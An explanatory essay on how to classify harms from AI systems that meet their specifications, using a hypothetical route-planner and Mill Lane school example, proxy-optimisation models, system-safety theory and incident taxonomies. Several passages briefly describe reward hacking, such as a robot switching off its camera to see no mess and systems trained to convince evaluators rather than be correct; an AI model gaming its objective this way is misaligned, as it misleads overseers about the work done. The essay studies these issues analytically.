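# Unintended harms from AI systems that meet their specifications

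## What it means for a system to meet its specification and still do harm

An AI system can pass every test its developers set and still cause harm that nobody intended. A social media feed that ranks posts by the activity they attract may spread outrage. A health programme that predicts patients' costs may overlook sick people whose care has so far cost little. Researchers, engineers and courts have all dealt with such harms, but they disagree about how to classify them. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because writers use words such as "specification", "unintended" and "emergent" in different ways.

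In a hypothetical example, a delivery firm buys software to plan its vans' routes. The contract requires the lowest average delivery time within traffic law, and the firm accepts the software after a trial in which delivery times fall by 8%. The software then sends 300 vans a day down Mill Lane, a narrow street beside a primary school, because this saves ninety seconds on many trips, and within a month a van hits a child.

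Classifying the case means asking whether the system did what its specification required, whether anyone sought the harm, and whether anyone knew it was likely. A specification is what developers require a system to do, whether they wrote it down or built it into the system's acceptance tests and its objective (the quantity that training or tuning increases or decreases). The routing software met its specification in this sense, and nobody wanted a child hurt. It is unclear from the story whether anyone knew that harm was likely.

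Small changes to the facts would put the harm in a different category. If a software error had sent vans the wrong way up a one-way street, that would be a malfunction, because the system would have departed from its specification. If a dispatcher with a grudge had entered false road closures to flood a neighbour's street with vans, that would be misuse, which means using a system to do harm against its developer's intentions. In the original case, nobody at the firm knew about the traffic on Mill Lane, so the injury is an unintended side effect, a harm that nobody sought and that follows from a system meeting its specification. If an engineer had spotted that traffic during the trial and told a manager, the manager might have left the objective alone because avoiding the lane would take ninety seconds longer. Nobody would have wanted the injury in that case either, but the route past the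 school would be a design choice, something that a person chose, or kept, while knowing or accepting its effects.

That last version is both a side effect and a design choice, because the first term depends on what people sought and the second on what they knew. Published schemes often allow only one of these labels. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which concerns tracing AI agents back to the people who run them, divides harm by the operator's intent alone. Benign operators cause harm unintentionally, while malicious ones deploy an agent in order to cause it. The paper puts over-optimisation of a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what people care about) on the benign side. The manager who read the engineer's warning and did nothing would also fall on that side.

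Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, do consider foresight. They call a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, negligent if nobody foresaw it but somebody could have, intentional if someone caused it deliberately but without malice, and malicious if it began with a wish to do damage. The manager fits these categories badly too. The harm was foreseen, which rules out "negligent", and calling it deliberately caused seems too strong. One of their real cases resembles Mill Lane. Shift-scheduling software at Starbucks optimised for hour-by-hour business needs and left workers with erratic hours. They code this failure as trivially preventable and negligent, which by their definition means that nobody foresaw it.

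A malfunction can also be something that people knowingly accepted, as when a firm ships a product with a bug it knows about. Users can do damage without meaning to, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) counts as "unintentional" the harms that arise when users unknowingly misuse a system or take it outside its intended scope. An example would be a bus company that used the van software for its coaches and sent them over a bridge too weak for them. This would not be misuse in the sense above, because the company had no harmful purpose.

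Harm can count as an AI incident even if the system did not malfunction. The definition in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts any event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. One of its examples, described without mention of a malfunction, is a set of changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

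### Levels of specification

Whether a system met its specification depends on which specification is meant. Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind distinguished three kinds in September 2018, in the first post on a blog announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is what they write down and build into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system actually does.

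*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains three levels of specification with the example of a robot that carries a mug. The ideal specification is what the designers want, which is for the robot to move the mug to a new place within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is the mathematical expression they give the robot as a proxy for what they want. It might reward keeping a distance from other objects and penalise slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is how the robot behaves in a real kitchen.

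When behaviour departs from the design specification, the system has malfunctioned. When the design specification departs from the ideal one, the system can do what its designers wrote and still fail to do what they wanted, as the van software did. Safety engineers have older terms for checking for these problems. They use verification to check whether a system meets its specification, and validation to answer the question "did I build the right system?", as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) phrases it. The van software would pass verification but fail validation. Machine learning adds new ways to produce a gap between ideal and revealed specifications, but the gap is not unique to machine learning or even to software, as Alexander (2018) pointed out in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers weeks after the DeepMind post.

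*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a simple mathematical form to the gap between what people want and the objective they specify. Let H(p) be the value people would place on a plan p, and S(p) the score the specification gives it. The specification is defective if at least one plan with the highest S would be unacceptable to people. H and S can differ without causing harm. If S is always twice H plus ten, for example, both rank the plans in the same order. The problem arises when the rankings differ near the top. If S counts only minutes and H also counts danger to children, the two will favor different plans when the quickest route runs past the school.

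If S and H never differ by more than ε on any available plan, the plan with the highest S falls short of the best possible H by at most 2ε, because the specification can underrate the plan people would prefer by ε and overrate the selected plan by another ε. This guarantee requires the limit to hold for every plan the system could choose. A trial measures the error only on the plans that turn up in the trial, and a search for high scores may well end at a plan where the error is much larger. The guarantee also does not help if H itself leaves out some severe outcome.

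One difficulty with the three levels is deciding how much the word "specification" covers. Rudner and Toner restrict it to the objective. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, use it much more broadly. For a system that learns by trial and error, they include the training environment and the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Suppose the routing software had learned to plan routes in a simulated town without schools. For Kenton and colleagues, that would be a mistake in the specification. Under the narrower definition, it looks more like a lack of robustness, meaning that the system copes badly with conditions it had not met before. Because the same facts fit both descriptions, a count of "specification failures" means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

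A second difficulty, and I think the more serious one for evidence, would be easy to miss: nobody writes the ideal specification down.

Outsiders have to guess what a designer wanted. Rudner and Toner, for example, write that the ideal for a social media feed would "presumably" be engagement without radicalisation. A company may have wished for exactly that, or given radicalisation no thought. They acknowledge that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if its designer is indifferent. If the delivery firm never cared about Mill Lane, then its wish, its written objective and the vans' behaviour all match, and the child is still hurt. *The Singapore Consensus* avoids the problem by asking whether a specification meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society", though these three may want different things.

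### Unintended and unforeseen

In safety engineering, a harm can be unintended even if people expected it, whereas in everyday speech an unintended harm is usually a surprise. Scott and Yampolskiy quote the engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of an accident as an "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected) event" that causes a given level of loss. Car crashes fit this definition because road planners expect thousands of them, even though they don't want any to happen.

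In a 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action, the sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why people fail to foresee what their actions will bring about. One is ignorance, and the delivery firm may not have known that there was a school. Another is error, often the assumption that what worked before will work again, as when a firm carries over a method from a town with wider streets. A third is the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider what else the action will do. A manager who watches delivery times and never opens the map of routes fits that description. The other two are basic values, which can demand an action whatever follows from it, and predictions that defeat themselves by changing what people do. Routing software can do something similar to the last of these when it forecasts an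 empty lane and fills it by sending everyone there.

Immediacy of interest makes it hard to say whether anyone knew. The manager did not foresee the injury, but only because of where the manager chose to look. This differs considerably from the ignorance of someone who had no means of finding out, and a yes-or-no answer does not record the difference.

Merton's 1936 title used the word "unanticipated". Later writers, and Merton himself, came to use "unintended" as if it meant the same, and in 2015 Frank de Zwart argued that this had hidden the consequences that people anticipate but do not intend. A doctor who prescribes a drug, for example, does not intend its side effects, but knows of them and weighs them against the cure. De Zwart argued that calling such effects only "unintended" suggests that nobody foresaw them, when somebody may have, and hides the choice that somebody made. *Differentiating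 Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones* (Singh and Kotasthane, 2017) adapted his scheme for policy analysis.

De Zwart's evidence that people foresaw the harm is stronger in some examples than in others. De Zwart cites research by Susan Greenhalgh which found that Chinese officials had anticipated the shortage of girls under the one-child policy, and that the authorities forbade scholars to study it. Writers often describe this shortage (118 boys were born for every 100 girls in 2010) as an unintended consequence of the policy. Greenhalgh's research is evidence about what particular people knew. For performance targets in public bodies, de Zwart argues instead that managers probably foresaw the bad effects because handbooks have long documented them. This shows that managers could have known, not that they did, and de Zwart grants that each case would need testing. Similarly, in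 software, a general awareness that route planners push traffic into side streets is weaker evidence of foresight than an engineer's memo about Mill Lane.

### Emergent harms and the three views

"Emergent" causes similar confusion. Suppose three delivery firms use route planners, and each sends a hundred vans a day down Mill Lane at about the same hour. The lane can easily carry any one firm's vans, but with all three it jams, and an ambulance cannot get through. The jam is emergent because it arises from the interaction of parts, people and setting, rather than from any one part alone. Testing each firm's software separately would not reveal it. But a traffic engineer with all three sets of routes could have predicted it, so an emergent harm need not be unforeseen.

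Sienicki and Sienicki use "emergent" differently, to describe a strategy that designers did not explicitly encode or anticipate. In that sense, one firm's discovery of the shortcut is already emergent, even with no other firm involved. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the word in both senses. It applies "emergent" to risks from the way AI deployments interact with social and economic structures, which tests of individual systems might miss, and elsewhere to unplanned behaviour such as reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Only the sense involving interaction is relevant to whether a faulty part caused a harm.

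There are three competing views of these harms. The first is that the specification is at fault because the designers wrote down something other than what they wanted. Kenton and colleagues call this a mistake, and Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) trace it to "poor design" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The second is that the harms arise from the whole arrangement of software, people, institutions and setting, and that a search for the faulty part may find none. The third is that the harms are design choices, because somebody knew what effects the objective was having and kept it.

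## The view that a wrong specification is a fault

People who classify AI side effects as accidents and failures consider a wrong specification an engineering error like any other. If a contractor builds a footbridge exactly as drawn, it may still collapse because the engineer underestimated the weight of a crowd. The engineer made a mistake, and the fact that the bridge matched its drawings does not excuse the collapse. On this view, the firm that asked its route planner only for the lowest delivery time within traffic law also made an engineering error.

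Treating a wrong specification as a fault has practical advantages. If the objective was wrong, someone can correct it, and engineers elsewhere can check their systems for the same mistake.

### Side effects as accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues (2016), is an early and influential statement of this view. They wanted to move the discussion of AI accidents away from speculation about superintelligence and towards problems that engineers could study with existing methods. The paper describes an accident as a case in which a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results".

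The paper sorts accidents by where the work went wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but be unable to check it often enough, as when a cleaning robot would have to ask the office staff about every object before throwing it away. In other cases the objective is right but the system learns badly, from too little data or the wrong data. Only a wrong objective produces harm from a system that meets its specification, and that harm would occur "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More data might correct a system that misreads road signs, but it would only help the van software find Mill Lane sooner.

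The main example of a wrong objective in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may do a great deal of damage for a tiny gain on the task. The paper calls this a negative side effect and separates it from reward hacking, such as a robot switching off its camera because it earns reward for seeing no mess. Reward hacking leaves the task undone, since the office is still dirty, whereas the robot that breaks the vase does deliver the box.

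A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and no designer can list every disruption in advance. The designer should have asked for something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense", which is hard to write as a formula. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a random change is more likely to spoil the arrangement than improve it. They conceded that each designer could deal with side effects as part of getting the objective right, but they preferred to look for a general solution, since knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning.

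The solutions they considered had problems of their own. A penalty for any change to the room would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing it. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. A penalty on the robot's influence over its surroundings could even lead the robot to smash the vase now, to remove the option of breaking it later. The comparison with the bridge is weaker as a result, because an engineer who underestimates a crowd can look up the correct load, whereas in 2016 nobody had a correct formula for avoiding side effects.

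The paper also describes avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. This comparison counts against classifying these harms as errors. A factory that saves money by emptying waste into a river imposes an externality, but its machinery has not failed, and its owners may have made no mistake about what they wanted.

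Three years later, Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center included side effects in a list of failures for engineers. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) separates eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary attacks a system, from six unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The six are reward hacking, side effects (illustrated with the same vase), differences between the testing and operating environments, naturally occurring inputs that confuse the system, common corruptions such as tilted or noisy images, and incomplete testing in realistic conditions.

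Read strictly, "formally correct" fits reward hacking and side effects but little else on the list. In one example, software agents learned in simulation to reach a goal without touching lava, but failed when researchers moved the lava slightly. Touching lava violates a specification that requires the agent to avoid it. The heading therefore covers both systems that met their specifications and systems that did not.

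The mixture makes sense because the taxonomy was meant to give software developers, security responders, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. Microsoft changed its development process to use it. A team that has to stop a harmful output may not at first care much whether the objective or the learning caused it. Microsoft later extended the approach to AI agents, as *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes, and revised the result in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026).

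### How pursuing a proxy can reduce value

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities rely on it for control. He was talking about monetary policy, but people now apply the remark, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe four ways this can happen, drawn from work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and the delivery firm could run into all of them. If the firm tries fifty route plans for a day each and keeps the fastest, that plan may have been fastest because traffic was light that day. Saving minutes may be harmless while the firm can do it by avoiding jams, but become harmful once the only way to save more is to use lanes like Mill Lane. Short delivery times may have coincided with happy customers because well-staffed depots produced both, in which case pressing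 drivers to hurry will shorten the times without making customers happier. Finally, drivers who know what the firm measures may mark parcels as delivered before they reach the door.

The case of Mill Lane involves no luck and no cheating. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyzed cases like it mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Because resources are limited, only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. C also rises with every attribute, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The system then moves through feasible states until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it without limit.

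If the process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the score, so the process would not have settled.

This need not do any damage. A firm that leaves the cleanliness of its vans out of the objective will end up with dirty vans, which may not matter to it. Serious harm requires that some omitted attribute can fall far enough to hurt. It also requires that, for any level of utility u, the feasible states that provide at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under this condition, for any level of utility, a low enough floor on the attributes guarantees that optimisation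 ends at or below that level. The proof holds for every choice of proxy attributes and every optimisation algorithm. Diminishing returns to each attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition.

Suppose someone has ten free hours a week, spends *a* hours on a video app and *b* hours with friends, and values the week at ln(*a*) + ln(*b*), so that each extra hour of either adds less than the hour before. The app's developer measures only *a*.

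| Hours on the app (a, the proxy) | Hours with friends (b) | True value, ln(a) + ln(b) | Rate at which value changes as a rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 | +0.375 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | −0.375 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −9.9 |

Between two hours and five, the proxy and the true value rise together, and a trial over that range would make the proxy look excellent. At eight hours the value is back at 2.77, so a study that compared only the start and the end would find no harm. By 9.9 hours nearly everything has gone, while the proxy has almost doubled since the best week. The app worked in the same way throughout. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that utility exists for every conceivable state, and a negative number has no real logarithm, so the example illustrates their model without meeting all its conditions.)

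Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example that is closer to a real feed. A designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. The best ranking provides 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system instead maximizes a proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total falls from 20 to 14.1. In their simulations, every pair of attributes they tried as a proxy eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

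These results concern an idealised optimiser with nothing to stop it. They show that a system can lower value by working well, which is the mechanism that the fault view depends on. Measurements would be needed to tell whether any actual feed has passed its turning point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered two ways to prevent the loss. If the system could hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in a suitable proxy would be a real gain, but they accepted that this is hard when nobody knows the full list of attributes. Their alternative was to let people revise the proxy while the system runs. In the worst case this does not help, because a system might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in the proxy, and then the only safe course is to switch it off at once. The prospects are better if the system wastes nothing and does not change the world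 faster than people can react. People can then put into the proxy the attributes they care about most at the present state, let the system move a short distance from that state, and reassess.

In the ten-hour example, this advice is easy to follow. At two hours on the app, an extra hour there is worth four times as much as an extra hour with friends (1/2 against 1/8), so the system should increase hours on the app. At five hours the two are equal, and the developer should stop. Beyond that, the proxy should switch to b. The objective was right at two hours and wrong at eight, so any mistake was in leaving the proxy alone after the fifth hour, rather than in writing the wrong objective, which is where *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* located the error. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly cites the model among works on limiting how far a system optimises, rather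 than on finding a perfect objective.

### The categories of the *International AI Safety Report*

The fault view also appears in official assessments. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions occur when systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, while systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, come from widespread deployment across society and the economy.

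The report's glossary defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. This is broader than a departure from the specification, because a system can follow its specification and still not do what the person who wrote it intended. The definition therefore covers systems given the wrong objective, and the report's chapter on malfunctions discusses "goal misspecification", which the glossary calls a failure mode. The chapter's example is an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers.

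The report discusses most side effects of this kind outside its malfunctions chapter, so that chapter is not a full list of specification faults. Under malicious use, a section on manipulation covers products that developers optimised for engagement and that may foster psychological dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs. It describes these effects as unintended. Under systemic risks, a section on human autonomy covers companion apps and the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The cause is much the same under all three headings. Bengio and colleagues seem to have grouped the effects by the kind of harm, and they state that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

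Other cases fall outside the report. It covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes a route planner or a programme that predicts health costs, and the 2026 edition dropped bias from its scope. The systems-safety researcher Roel Dobbe has criticised the previous edition for framing safety too technically.

The definition's phrase "developer or user" also leaves unclear whose intention counts when the two differ. Someone may open a companion app for an hour's company, while its developer intends it to fill the whole evening. If the app fills the evening, it has operated as the developer intended but not as the user did.

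### When an omission is a defect

Every specification leaves something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares specifications with contracts between people. An ideal contract would state what to do in every contingency, but real contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. They still work because people fill the gaps from a shared background of law and custom. A courier's contract need not mention slowing down for children, since any sensible driver will do it. Route-planning software lacks this background unless somebody supplies it, so the same omission is more dangerous when software does the job.

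However, an omission can make a system more dangerous without making its specification defective. If omission alone were a defect, every system ever built would have one, and the word would apply to a pocket calculator as much as to the van software. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in their October 2026 paper that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions open to the system. By their test, set out earlier, a specification is defective only if at least one of the top-scoring plans is unacceptable to people.

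The test gives sensible results in some awkward cases. Suppose two route plans tie for the shortest time, and only one runs past the school. The specification is defective even if the software happens to pick the plan that avoids the school, or if a dispatcher vetoes the bad plan every morning. The defect makes harm possible, but harm may never occur. Suppose instead that the firm uses the same software, with the same objective, on an island where every fast road is wide and empty. All the top-scoring plans are acceptable there, so the specification is not defective. An engineer who examined only the code and the written objective therefore could not tell whether the specification was defective.

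Harm alone also doesn't show that the objective was faulty. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against automatically attributing an observed failure to the objective, since the cause may lie in learning, execution, or some combination of them. In the ten-hour example, when the person moves from two hours on the app to five, their friends lose three hours of company a week and may well be worse off. Yet a system with the person's true and complete values as its objective would have recommended exactly that week. A perfect specification of one person's values can still harm somebody else, and even a specification that weighed everyone's interests would have to trade some against others.

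If any harm proved a fault, "malfunction" would lose its current meaning. Engineers who hear that a system malfunctioned now look for a gap between what it did and what its specification required. If the word meant only that somebody had been hurt, they couldn't tell from it whether to repair the code, change the objective or take the system out of that setting. It would also settle the dispute about classification by definition, since no system could do harm without malfunctioning.

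*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* avoids this result by counting a harm as an accident only if the designer intended something else and did not expect the harm. But this category is narrower than its defenders may want. The manager who read the warning about Mill Lane and kept the objective expected the danger, so what followed was not an accident in that sense.

### Verification and validation

Defenders of the fault view have a good reply, based on the engineers' distinction between verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it is the right system to build. They can accept that a harm need not prove a fault by itself, and locate the fault in releasing a system that competent validation would have rejected. "Malfunction" can then still refer only to systems that fail verification, while "specification fault" covers those that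 pass verification but fail validation. The footbridge had a specification fault, because an independent reviewer checking the loads would have rejected the drawings.

The delivery firm never validated the software, because its trial measured only delivery times, which were already in the contract. To validate it, someone would have had to look at a map of the new routes, ride in a few vans, and talk to the people who live along the way.

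This reply also helps in assigning blame. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) suggests that a poorly specified objective may involve negligence when the designer did not reasonably foresee how the system would act. It is hard to judge in the abstract what a designer should have foreseen, but easier to judge what normal validation would have found.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that developers must test a proxy under the same selection pressures and interventions that it will later guide. A trial that took the app's users from two hours to five would not show what happens at eight. The developer would have to push the trial further than it expects users to go, or keep measuring after release. Siva Kumar and colleagues list incomplete testing in realistic conditions as a failure in its own right. In their example, defenders of self-driving cars may worry about an attacker tampering with a stop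 sign, when it is more realistic that the wind has knocked the sign down.

Validation still requires someone to choose a standard. The app's 9.9 hours a week is a success if the developer validates against its own need for advertising revenue, but a failure if it validates against what users would want on reflection. Engineers can do either check competently, but their methods do not determine which one they should do. The fault view works best where people agree on the standard, such as that a bridge must not fall down or that a van route must not endanger children.

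Even with an agreed standard, some harms can occur without a faulty specification. Each of the three delivery firms that jammed Mill Lane might have validated its planner carefully with residents, and everyone might have agreed that a hundred vans a day was tolerable. The ambulance would still have been stuck behind the firms' combined three hundred vans. Safety engineers recognise that this kind of accident can happen without any component failing.

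## The view that these harms arise from the whole and from no faulty part

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are "normal" in some complex systems. He meant that these systems can fail while running as designed, because their parts can interact in ways the designers did not foresee. He did not mean that accidents are frequent. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has likewise argued that losses can occur even when every component meets its requirements. If they are right, a search for a faulty part may find nothing, and some harms need a category separate from those caused by component failure.

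### Accidents without a failed component

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this tradition, which engineers call system safety, to AI. AUC is a common score for a model's performance. They treat such scores, along with test results for bias, robustness and alignment, as facts about a component. Good results are necessary, but they do not show that the component will be safe when used with other software, by staff with their own habits and managers with deadlines.

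A component can pass its tests and still contribute to an accident because the tests rest on assumptions about its surroundings. Suppose each of the three delivery firms tested its route planner before the other two had one. Each could then assume that traffic in Mill Lane would stay light, an assumption that held in every trial but failed once all three planners were running. Kroll and colleagues point out that verification and validation generally don't reveal how a complex system will behave when its components are combined. A supporter of the fault view could reply that somebody should validate the whole, but nobody commissioned the three firms' combined traffic or wrote down what it was required to do.

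Kroll and colleagues' main historical example is the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor's operators insisted that they had followed procedure, and by the paper's account the investigation found no specific component failure. But the paper also mentions design flaws that the Soviet nuclear industry had ignored. This weakens the example as evidence for a separate class of harms, because a supporter of the fault view would call a flawed reactor design a faulty specification. The Boeing 737 MAX better shows the importance of setting. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

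Writers in this tradition disagree about what anyone can do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) takes Perrow's theory to imply that severe incidents are inevitable over time in systems as complex as general-purpose AI. Kroll and colleagues are less fatalistic, partly because they think people usually knew of the risks before the great disasters. They follow Leveson in looking for hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss. In Mill Lane, the hazard is a lane too full for an ambulance to pass, and the loss is the harm to the patient. An engineer can limit the number of vans in the lane without first working out which firm's van made it too full.

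Safety checks are also parts of the whole, and they can all work while the organisation becomes less safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies could complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. The phrase in its title comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion, which found that an organisation can come to accept a degraded state as normal when nothing bad follows at once. A delivery firm might likewise come to accept ten near misses a month outside the school as normal, even if it filed each report correctly.

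### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a system behaved in an unintended way or a person did something wrong. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and fully or not at all, which contributed to a war that many describe as largely the result of defensive decisions. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the idea but does not prove it.

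Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives, and how existing incentives affect the technology. They distinguish it from the accident and misuse perspectives by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and a criminal without access to a system could not misuse it. But in many structural cases, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

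The result of this test can depend on details that seem unimportant. Suppose Mill Lane jams when more than 150 vans use it in the busiest hour. The three firms send 100 vans each, so if one stayed away, the other two would still block the ambulance, and the test classes the risk as structural. If the lane were a little wider and jammed at 250 vans, the harm would be the same and just as emergent, but any one firm could prevent it by staying away, so the risk would no longer count as structural.

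If one firm stayed away, the relief would be temporary, because the lane would become quicker and the other two planners would send more vans down it until it jammed again. The test also needs a rule about who counts as an agent, since the council, acting alone, could close the lane to through traffic in an afternoon. The test makes most sense if "one agent" means one of the competitors, and the authorities that set the rules for all of them count as part of the remedy.

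Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop and that engineers had switched off its emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Leaving the brake on would probably have saved this victim, but it would not have removed the pressure on whoever made the next decision.

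The crash therefore had structural causes, but particular people also made a choice. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, including one that also involves individual choices, so asking what proportion of AI risks are structural makes little sense. A reader objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, because the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. One of the post's writers replied that it was partly an accident but also had structural causes. The writer had come to find the idea of structural risk more confusing than useful, since harm often comes from a mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives. If so, structural risk cannot be a third class beside malfunctions and design choices, though it can help explain why people allow either.

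*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches highly skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. It lists four areas of risk. The first is misuse, and the second is misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The third is mistakes, in which the system's outputs directly cause harm that it did not know would follow, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. The fourth is structural risks, which come from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems. In these cases, changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

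The original Mill Lane accident would be a mistake in this scheme, because the software did not know that the lane passed a school. A planner that misread a one-way sign would also be making a mistake, so the category combines malfunctions with harms from systems that met their specifications. The boundary with misalignment depends on what the system knew, regardless of what any manager knew. A social media feed is harder to place, because "mistakes" covers only short sequences of outputs that directly cause harm, and a feed's effects may build up over months.

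Shah and colleagues group risks into four areas by the kind of remedy each needs, and say that the areas are not a categorisation. They leave mistakes and structural risks out of the paper. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to deal with most mistakes. Structural risks often need a remedy of their own, and often new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone. So most of the harms that arise when systems meet their specifications fall into the two areas that the paper leaves out.

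### Integration harm in incident reports

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 incidents that relies on journalists' reports. CSET researchers had already studied over 200 of these incidents in depth, tracing the events that led from a system's behaviour to the harm. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from the recurring patterns, three intentional and three unintentional.

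| Mechanism | How the harm arises | One of Hoffmann's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | Developers build the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that create sexual images of people without their consent |
| AI misuse (intentional) | Users do harm with it against the developers' intentions | State-sponsored hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems (intentional) | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards |
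| AI failures (unintentional) | The system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output | Arkansas software that miscalculated home care for more than 19% of recipients |
| Failures of human oversight (unintentional) | A person and a system working together fail | Reviewers who trusted voice-recognition software that flagged 97% of English tests |
| Integration harm (unintentional) | A working system does harm in an unsuitable setting | Shift scheduling at Starbucks |

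Integration harm is close to the kind of harm this view describes. The system functions as intended and nobody is attacking or misusing it, but putting it into a particular setting causes harm that nobody intended.

Hoffmann illustrates this view with an audit of Amazon, which found that searches for popular vaccine-related terms displayed products containing misinformation above accurate ones. Customers who had interacted with misleading products were also more likely to find others on their home pages. Hoffmann attributes this to the normal functioning of algorithms that promote popular and relevant products. Another example is the scheduling software at Starbucks, which often gave workers erratic shifts at short notice.

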